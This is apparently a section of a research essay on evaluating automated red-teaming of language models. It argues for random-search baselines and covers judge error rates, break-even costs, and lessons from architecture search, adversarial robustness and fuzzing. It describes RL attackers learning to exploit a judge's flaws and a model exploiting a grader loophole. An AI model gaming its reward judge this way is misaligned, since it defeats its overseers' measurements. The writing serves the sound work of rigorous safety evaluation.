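Architecture researchers had a good reason to keep random-search baselines small, since the 24 random networks in the DARTS paper took about four GPU-days to train. A prompt usually takes seconds to test, so a red-teamer can run thousands of random attempts with less compute than it takes to train a few networks.

Training an attacker takes a lot of compute. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA used 16 high-end GPUs for about 15 hours per pass through the training data. Their best attacker needed three passes, or roughly 30 GPU-days. An untrained attacker making the same number of attempts would have needed less compute because it skips the weight updates. Anyone with enough compute to train an RL attacker can usually run the random baseline as well.

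Permission is a bigger obstacle to prompt search than cost. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, tested only models with public weights. It reports that sending harmful prompts to commercial services often led to account suspensions, which made large experiments impractical and could bias the results by cutting some runs short. Biroli also left out commercial models, partly because their terms of service forbid such tests.

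Account suspensions would affect random search more than a trained attacker. If random search needs 100 calls per success and the trained attacker needs 4, random search sends 25 times as many harmful prompts for the same number of successes. A provider might suspend the account running the search before the full budget is used.

The case for a random-search baseline is stronger for open models and for developers who test their own systems, because the baseline costs little to run in those cases. Outside researchers who study closed models have a good reason to run a smaller one.

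### One good design or many different failures

White and colleagues define the basic aim of architecture search as finding one design with the highest possible validation accuracy within a budget, so the search can discard every other design. Some red-teaming also needs only one result because, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, a single example is enough to prove that a failure can happen. But developers who want to fix a model usually need many different failures, and a success rate doesn't show how many different ones a search has found.

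Suppose a trained attacker succeeds in 900 of 1,000 attempts, always by causing the same kind of failure, while random draws succeed in only 100 of 1,000, spread evenly over 20 kinds. The trained attacker has a much higher success rate, but it has found only one kind of failure, while the random draws have probably found all 20.

Coverage measures this directly. The researcher lists requests or categories of failure in advance and counts how many have at least one success. The count is easy to interpret, but it excludes any kind of failure that nobody thought to list.

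Diversity scores don't need a list. Software turns each prompt into an embedding, a long series of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the embeddings in pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A common diversity score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs.

A diversity score based on average similarity can hide repetition. If an attacker has two unrelated tricks and writes each one five times, 20 of the 45 pairs of prompts have similarity 1 and 25 have similarity 0, so the diversity score is 0.56. A second attacker that writes ten different prompts, with similarity 0.5 between every pair, scores only 0.50, even though it has found ten attacks instead of two.

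Attackers can also raise their diversity score without finding anything new. Beutel and colleagues found that adding arbitrary text was an easy way to make prompts look different, so they penalised length. In their experiments, attacks from the curiosity method scored as fairly diverse but appeared "fairly uniform to the human eye".

A diversity score should also cover only the attacks that worked. The untrained attacker in Beutel and colleagues' jailbreak test had the highest diversity score, but about 99% of its prompts failed, so the score is a poor measure of how varied its successful attacks were. Padmakumar and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only successful attacks.

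With enough attempts, success rates can stop distinguishing between methods. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the best of ten attempts at each goal, ordinary RL and multi-step RL both succeeded 100% of the time, though their diversity scores were 0.02 and 0.15, respectively.

Wanting variety strengthens the case for a random baseline, because training can reduce variety, while independent draws keep whatever variety the starting attacker had. It also changes what the comparison should count, because a learned method can succeed repeatedly on the same easily broken requests, as it did in the experiment by Zymet and colleagues.

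### A trained attacker can be used again

Architecture search produces a network that anyone can reuse, whether it was found by a sophisticated method or by random sampling. RL red-teaming produces not only prompts but also an attacker that can write new prompts for new requests. Counting all of the attacker's training compute against its results on one small test would understate its value.

How much reuse it takes to repay the training depends on three numbers. If training takes T queries, random search needs a queries per success and the trained attacker needs b, the two methods have used the same number of queries after

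T / (a − b)

successes. Suppose training takes 200,000 queries, random search needs 100 queries per success, and the trained attacker needs 4. Each success then saves 96 queries, and training has paid for itself after about 2,080 successes.

| Successes wanted | Queries for random search | Queries for the trained attacker, including training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,000 | 200,800 |
| 2,080 | 208,000 | 208,320 |
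| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 240,000 |

A team that wants one success on each of 200 requests should use random search. Training an attacker is far better for testing 20 models on 500 requests each, provided that the attacker works equally well on all the models.

The figures from Padmakumar and colleagues give a much later break-even point. Training used about 543,000 attacks and, on the kinds of goal it covered, cut the average number of attempts per success from 2.95 to 1.18. At that rate, the trained attacker would need about 306,000 successes to save as many attempts as training used. Training saved few attempts per success because detailed instructions had already made the untrained attacker very effective.

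Reuse also has limits. The attacker that did best in validation was trained against Gemma 3 12B and tested against both that model and Qwen3-8B. For some goals not used in training, its success peaked before the third pass, which suggests that it was overfitting to the training goals.

Random search can also reuse its results, because a prompt that worked on one request or model may work on another. A fair comparison would let the baseline store its successful prompts, as REPRO does.

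The possibility of reuse weakens the case for a baseline that gives random search all the attacker's training queries for a single small test. Some baseline is still needed, because calculating the break-even point requires measuring how many queries random search needs per success.

### The judge's mistakes add up

In architecture search, a lucky score may make a network look a few tenths of a point better than it is, and retraining the winner exposes the error. In red-teaming, one mistaken verdict can make a complete failure count as a full success.

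Suppose a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 200 attempts at the same request is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

If a judge wrongly marks about 0.5% of failed attempts as successes, the chance of at least one such error on a request is about 10% with 20 attempts and over 99% with 1,000. An attack that never worked could get a high success rate by making many attempts. Errors on the same request are often related, so the real figures may be lower, but random search usually makes more attempts than its rivals and so has more chances to benefit from these errors.

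Actual judges can be much worse than this. Biroli ran two judges on the same replies and found that one flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. A person who didn't know the verdicts then checked a sample and agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. These figures imply the first judge wrongly flagged about 3.8% of all replies. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts would be 98% with the first judge and about 6% with the second.

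*A Coin Flip for Safety* ran five attacks on four open models, used one judge to select replies that looked harmful, and had people label more than 6,000 of them. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling the truly harmful replies from the harmless ones. Selecting replies this way left hard cases, so the four judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. But the hard cases determine an attack's measured success rate, so errors on them can change how attacks rank.

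Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts per request, had the highest uncorrected success rate on one model. Its rate was the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This correction suits an attack that stops at the first flagged reply. If 20% of flags are correct, one flag has a 20% chance of being a real success, but ten independent flags have an 89% chance of including at least one. Collecting several flagged replies per request, as the researchers recommend, therefore makes the result more trustworthy.

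Using the same judge for every method doesn't guarantee fairness. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate for a single attempt is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failures that it flags. In their example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The same can happen with two attacks on one system, for instance if one produces garbled replies that the judge misclassifies.

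Learned attackers can benefit from the judge's mistakes in another way, because training rewards them for writing more of the prompts that cause those mistakes. An attacker can then earn its reward by finding a weakness in the judge instead of the target, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem. In early trials by Padmakumar and colleagues, attackers trained on one goal with a simple pattern-matching detector exploited the detector more often than attackers trained on many goals with a language-model judge.

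Experiments on mathematics problems show how such exploitation can start. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models using only a judge's verdict as the reward. In one check, the judge accepted every answer that lacked the usual box. A model began to exploit this flaw at training step 150, after about 300 unboxed answers had earned a reward. In another run, a model that hadn't been seeded with unboxed answers produced only 5 of them in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the flaw. An RL attacker would likewise have to stumble on a judge's flaw before learning to exploit it.

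Liu, Kemik and colleagues found cases in which their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, counted an attack as breaking a policy when the reply hadn't broken it. They warn against assuming that the attacker has learned to fool the judge whenever this happens.

Both the random baseline and the learned attack therefore need a second judge that played no part in the search. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) did this for an RL attacker, re-scoring its attacks with GPT-4o and comparing the automated scores with human ratings. A second language model may not be enough, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. People should also check a sample of successes from each method without knowing which method produced them.

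Judge errors weaken the case for using random search's uncorrected success rate as a baseline. A learned attack might score lower than random search only because the judge wrongly marked more of random search's attempts as successes, or higher only because the attack had learned to exploit the judge's errors.

### The target changes

CIFAR-10 contains the same photographs today as it did in 2016, so a researcher can rerun an old architecture search and compare the results. But companies often update or withdraw commercial language models without notice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives this as another reason for leaving those models out.

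An update to the target model can erase the benefit of training an attacker. In the break-even example, if the developer fixes the weakness after 1,000 successes, the trained attacker has saved 96,000 queries, but training it took 200,000. Random search requires no training, although its success rate may also fall after the update.

Developers can also use a trained attacker to improve the target. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest holding the attacker fixed and rewarding the target for resisting it. If the same attacker then rarely succeeds, the target may only have learned to recognise that attacker's style. Fresh prompts drawn at random from a different source would test more independently whether the target had become safer in general.

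However, random draws can't replace attackers that adapt, because a defence may stop nearly all random attempts and still fail against someone who studies its replies and changes tactics.

A changing target strengthens the case for rerunning a random baseline on each new version, since using the same prompts and budget gives a consistent measure of how the target has changed. Old baselines also become unreliable, because a difference between a new attack's results and last year's random-search results may come from an update to the target. Both methods should therefore run on the same saved version or, if there isn't one, during the same period.

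## Should the baseline be required?

Researchers in several neighbouring fields have already had to decide what to ask of people who publish randomised search methods. They have mostly given advice rather than rules, and their colleagues have followed it unevenly.

### The architecture-search checklist

Lindauer and Hutter list comparison with random sampling and random search as one of 14 recommended practices, which they also turned into a checklist for authors and reviewers. They describe the practices as guidelines to work towards. Most researchers don't have the compute for repeated runs on full-size problems, so Lindauer and Hutter suggest doing the extensive comparisons on lookup-table benchmarks such as NAS-Bench-101. Weight-sharing methods still have to run their whole search on these benchmarks, and Lindauer and Hutter say that nobody should expect many runs of them.

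It is unclear how many papers have followed the checklist. Lindauer and Hutter wrote that five recent papers opened at random would very likely contain most of the pitfalls they describe. Biderman and Scheirer reported that papers in the field typically compared methods only with one another, and that none of eight systems in a replication study had been rigorously compared with an adequate null model. Both complaints show why the field needed the checklist, but they date from about the time it appeared and so can't show whether it changed anything.

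Conferences had gone further on sharing code. According to Lindauer and Hutter, two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, had begun asking authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist. Authors increasingly had to justify withholding their code, and those without a good reason were less likely to have their papers accepted. Conferences could treat random baselines the same way.

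### Random search as a test for a failing attack

Researchers who study adversarial examples use random search for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. To test a defence, researchers attack it, typically by following the classifier's gradients. If the attack fails, either the defence is strong or the attack isn't working properly.

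In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven worked by making the gradients useless to an attacker. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One warning sign they list is a random search that succeeds where a gradient attack fails. They write that trying 100,000 or more random points near an image "should not find adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks do not".

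Carlini and colleagues (2019) included this test in a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* and called it "a very simple sanity check", but they didn't require it. They listed it among the items that apply to fewer evaluations, and described the whole checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. Some of the strongest defences of the time didn't satisfy every item.

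The test is easy to carry out properly. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, a 2020 paper on a defence for image classifiers, tried 100,000 random alterations of each image on which a gradient attack had failed despite 100 random restarts. None succeeded. A later revision of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) goes through the checklist in its appendix and includes random search among its attacks.

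Other researchers have explained the test away. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. It also contains a reply to the critique, in which the response to the checklist item on random noise is that Sabre's threat model covered only gradient-based attacks. That gives no reason to think that the gradient attacks had worked.

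The same test applies to red-teaming. A developer who ran only Rainbow Teaming against gpt-oss-120b, using He and colleagues' setup, would have seen no successes and might have thought the model very safe, even though random changes succeeded on most requests. So a random baseline is useful even to someone who doesn't care which algorithm deserves credit.

### What happened to the advice on fuzzing

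Fuzzing is the closest of these fields to automated red-teaming. A fuzzer randomly alters seed files, feeds them to a program and checks for crashes. Most modern fuzzers also use feedback, for example by keeping any altered file that makes the program run new parts of its code.

Some of the advice comes from software engineering more broadly. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand ask researchers to run a randomised algorithm many times and test the results statistically. *A Hitchhiker's guide to statistical tests for assessing randomized algorithms* reviews work from 2009 and 2010 and reports that studies tended not to account properly for randomness.

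Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, asked for more, including a "compelling baseline", a good sample of target programs and a count of real bugs. None of the 32 fuzzing papers they reviewed did everything on their list properly. They also ran a no-feedback control by switching off the code tracking in AFL, a popular fuzzer. The table shows the median crashes in 24 hours on a video-processing program. AFLFast is an improved version of AFL.

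| Seed file | AFL without feedback | AFL | AFLFast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0 | 382.5 | 369.5 |
| One valid video | 5,000 | 102 | 129 |

Feedback was essential when the fuzzer started from an empty file. With a valid video, the control found far more crashes, but it may not have found more bugs. Klees and colleagues traced 57,142 supposedly unique crashes in another program to nine bugs. AFL also uses code tracking to recognise repeated crashes, so switching it off may have inflated the control's count. Still, the result reversed when the starting file changed, so a red-teaming control run from only one set of starting prompts could give a misleading answer.

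Klees and colleagues' paper was influential, but many researchers didn't follow it. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published between 2018 and 2023. Of these, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Four papers didn't compare the new fuzzer with the one it was built on. In four others, the new fuzzer got extra preparation time that didn't count towards its budget. Red-teaming papers often similarly leave the calls used in training out of the budget.

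Some researchers followed the advice only in form. In 22 of the papers, they applied the recommended Mann–Whitney U test to five or fewer runs. With three runs per fuzzer, this test can't reach the usual 5% significance level, however different the results are.

Schloegel and colleagues also describe a random control for DARWIN, a fuzzer that uses an evolutionary algorithm to learn how often to apply each kind of alteration. The paper about DARWIN won an award at a leading security conference in 2023. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the evolved frequencies with random ones, redrawn at regular intervals, and changed nothing else. They found no statistically significant difference in how much code the two versions reached. Evolution may still have provided a small benefit that went undetected, but the original paper's comparisons with other fuzzers couldn't show whether evolution was responsible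 for DARWIN's results.

### Proposals for red-teaming

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, make the most detailed proposals for testing attacks on language models. They ask researchers to compare attacks at the same budget or at the same success rate. They also want papers to distinguish attacks that test many replies from attacks that optimize one prompt and test it once, because more attempts give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one.

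They doubt that good advice is enough. They want reviewers to reject papers that ignore basic standards, and conferences to adopt "mandatory" guidelines for each subfield. They argue that general rules work less well because researchers don't take a recommendation seriously when it is unrealistic or irrelevant to their work.

Neither they nor Chouldechova and colleagues propose requiring a random-search baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues come closest by advising researchers to compare many-attempt attacks with repeated sampling.

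### What a requirement would achieve

A no-feedback control separates the search strategy's contribution from those of the attacker model, starting prompts and budget, which a comparison with older attacks can't do. Others need that information to decide what to do next. If most of the success comes from the starting prompts, a company can copy them and skip weeks of work on reinforcement learning (RL), and researchers who want stronger attacks should look for better prompts. Developers need the information for defence too, because training a model to resist one learned attacker may help little if random draws from the same prompts succeed almost as often.

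The control is also simple to build, since the researcher only has to switch off the method's learning or selection. A researcher who compares a new method with five published attacks already runs six searches, so one more at the same budget adds about a sixth to the total compute.

Some of those published attacks need more computation than random search. Beyer and colleagues roughly estimate that GCG with its default settings runs the target 256,000 times per request. Each run processes the text once, and a 500-token reply takes 500 runs. By the same count, 100 random attempts by a frozen attacker model would take about 100,000 runs, half to write the prompts and half to generate the replies.

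### Objections and replies

Researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a random prompt. Random characters, random tactics and prompts from a frozen language model give baselines of very different strength, so a rule that asked only for "random search" would be too vague. But researchers who credit a result to their search strategy don't need a field-wide standard, because they can sample at random from their method's own candidate generator. This is harder for methods like GCG, which has no attacker model to freeze. Its nearest control draws tokens at random, which is a weak baseline. Researchers using such methods could add repeated sampling of the unchanged request, which is often a much stronger baseline.

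Query costs and account suspensions are a serious problem for outside researchers who study closed models. These researchers can make fewer queries by running the control on a sample of the requests. Running it on 50 of 200 requests, for example, adds a quarter as many calls as the method uses. That would be enough to tell a success rate of 2% from one of 40%, though not 70% from 80%. Researchers can also run the full control on an open model, but the result may not carry over to the closed one.

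A compulsory baseline might also be a weak one. Authors want their method to win, and the easiest way to satisfy the rule would be to run a random search with few attempts, as happened in early architecture-search papers. Readers might then trust the result more because the paper had met the standard.

Fuzzing papers show how this can happen. Reviewers like to see that a new fuzzer finds real vulnerabilities, and many authors show this by counting the CVEs they obtained. A CVE is an official identifier for a reported vulnerability. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 CVEs claimed in 35 papers and found that developers had fixed or at least acknowledged only 43% of them. Developers had ignored another 20%, some of which concerned abandoned software, while 11% were invalid and the remaining 26% were not yet public. In one case, researchers had obtained six CVEs for a single bug.

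A rule could prevent the most obvious abuses by requiring the control to have the same generator, starting prompts, judge, tuning and total budget as the method. Reviewers could check most of this from a short table in the paper. They probably couldn't check more, because, as Biderman and Scheirer point out, reviewers with five or six papers each don't have time to work with the code.

The rule should also require authors only to report the control, not to beat it. If a tie with random search meant rejection, authors would have an even stronger reason to run a weak control. A method that ties may still be worth publishing if it finds more varied failures or produces an attacker that others can reuse.

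Papers that recommend an attack for practical use should include simple handwritten attacks as well as the control, since a practical reader may care more about whether a complicated new attack beats those. Some researchers might prefer handwritten attacks as a more demanding test, such as the eight templates that did better than random changes in the comparison by He and colleagues. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of training. People did their own search when they wrote the templates, so an RL attacker could lose to them even if training had greatly improved it. It could also beat them only because it started from a better model.

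The last objection is that a failure matters however someone finds it. Athalye and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker needs only one way to bypass a defence. If a prompt makes an AI agent send private files to a stranger, the developer has to fix the problem whether the prompt came from RL, random search or an amateur. This is a good reason not to require a baseline from everyone, but a paper whose main claim is that its algorithm is good at finding such prompts should still include one.

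Research can also make progress without careful comparisons. Beyer and colleagues discuss this view alongside their own, noting that image generation advanced quickly despite much-criticised metrics. Red-teaming would probably continue to produce stronger attacks without random baselines too, but researchers would lack a reliable way to tell which parts of those attacks are worth building on.

### Four possible rules

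Conferences could require the baseline in every red-teaming paper. This rule would be easy to state, and there would be no argument about which papers it covers. But it would also apply to papers that describe a single vulnerability, a new set of test requests or a handwritten attack, where a no-feedback control may not make sense. Authors would add weak baselines to satisfy reviewers, which could make the whole requirement look pointless.

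A narrower rule would require the baseline only from papers that credit their search strategy for their results. This would match the required evidence to the claim, but reviewers would have to decide which papers give that credit. They could ask whether a paper's main claim would still hold if random search had done equally well. "These 36 models are all vulnerable" would still hold, but "our RL attacker finds failures that other methods miss" would not.

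REPRO, the evolutionary system, shows how the narrower rule would work. Alotaibi and Ahmed call their results a catalogue of which models it can break, and a catalogue needs no random baseline. They also concede that they haven't quantified the benefit of one component, the analysis of refusals. But they write that the system's intelligence should come from the algorithm's structure instead of the attacker model's capability. To support that idea, they would need a full no-feedback control, which their paper lacks. Under the narrower rule, they could either run that control or drop the claim.

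Authors might respond by making vaguer claims. A paper could describe an RL system at length and report a 95% success rate without saying outright that RL was the cause. Reviewers would have to consider what an ordinary reader would conclude from the title and abstract, as well as what the authors literally say.

A third possibility is to make authors **report the baseline or explain** why they didn't. This resembles the conference policies on code, and it suits researchers who lose access to a closed model halfway through a study. But authors can describe almost any omission as outside the scope of the work, as the reply about Sabre shows, so the rule would need guidance on which reasons are acceptable. A suspended account or a withdrawn model should count, particularly if the authors report a smaller baseline, but a claim that random attacks weren't part of the threat model should not,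 because real attackers can use them.

Finally, benchmark maintainers could run random search once on each target and publish the results. They have less reason to run a weak baseline because they have no method to promote. Google's FuzzBench already tests fuzzers under shared conditions. Maintainers could also mark the requests that models comply with after repeated sampling alone, which would show whether a benchmark is too easy to separate good methods from bad ones. Lindauer and Hutter raised the same concern about architecture-search benchmarks, where random search often comes within 0.5% of the best possible result.

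However, a shared baseline can't isolate the effect of the search strategy in a new paper that uses a different attacker model or different starting prompts. Even small differences in set-up can change the results. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable settings, all with a system prompt, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. They also found that switching between two common judges could shift results for particular attacks by up to 25%. A maintainer's baseline is therefore useful background, but researchers who want to credit their algorithm still have to run their own control. The baseline also helps only if researchers use the benchmark, and 61% of the fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed used no benchmark.

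The narrower rule seems the best of the four for conferences, with written explanations accepted when access or cost makes the control impossible. It requires the comparison only where readers need it.

### Three cases

The table shows what each rule would mean for a paper on a new RL algorithm, a report of one serious vulnerability, and a developer's safety test before releasing a model.

| Rule | New RL algorithm | One serious vulnerability | Pre-release safety test |
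|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper | Baseline required | Baseline required, though it adds little | Applies only if the developer publishes a paper |
| Papers that credit their search | Baseline required | No baseline needed | No baseline needed |
| Report or explain | Baseline or a good reason | One sentence of explanation | Applies only if the developer publishes a paper |
| Run by benchmark maintainers | Background only | Irrelevant | Helpful if the test uses the same benchmark |

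The case for requiring a baseline is clearest for the RL paper, which claims that training improves an attacker and should therefore show how the same attacker does without training. If the paper presents the trained attacker as a reusable tool, it should give the comparison both with and without the training calls included. If the experiments ended early because a provider closed the account, a control on part of the test would still be much better than none.

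Requiring a baseline in vulnerability reports would mostly cause delay. The developer needs to know that the failure is real and how to reproduce it, so it is better to require that information. One fuzzing paper that Schloegel and colleagues examined claimed seven vulnerabilities in modern browser engines. The browsers' developers had rejected all seven reports, six of them before the paper's submission deadline. Comparing the fuzzer with random search wouldn't have exposed that problem.

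Random draws can still help show how urgent a vulnerability is. If one ordinary prompt in 200 triggers a failure, users will soon run into it, whereas a failure that took a million attempts to find is mainly a danger if someone attacks the model deliberately.

The developer's safety test is almost the reverse of the vulnerability report. The narrower rule wouldn't apply, since the developer is measuring the model and not promoting an algorithm, but the developer has a stronger reason than most to run random search. It can query its own model without risking suspension, and an undetected failure in the attack would make an unsafe model look safe.

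Suppose a trained attacker breaks 30 of 200 requests and random search breaks 20, including 8 that the trained attacker missed. A developer who reported only the best attack would give a success rate of 15%. Counting a request as broken if either method succeeds gives 38 requests, or 19%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting for adversarial examples, where one success by any attack shows that an input is vulnerable. The eight missed requests are also a reason to check the trained attacker for faults before using it to test the next model.
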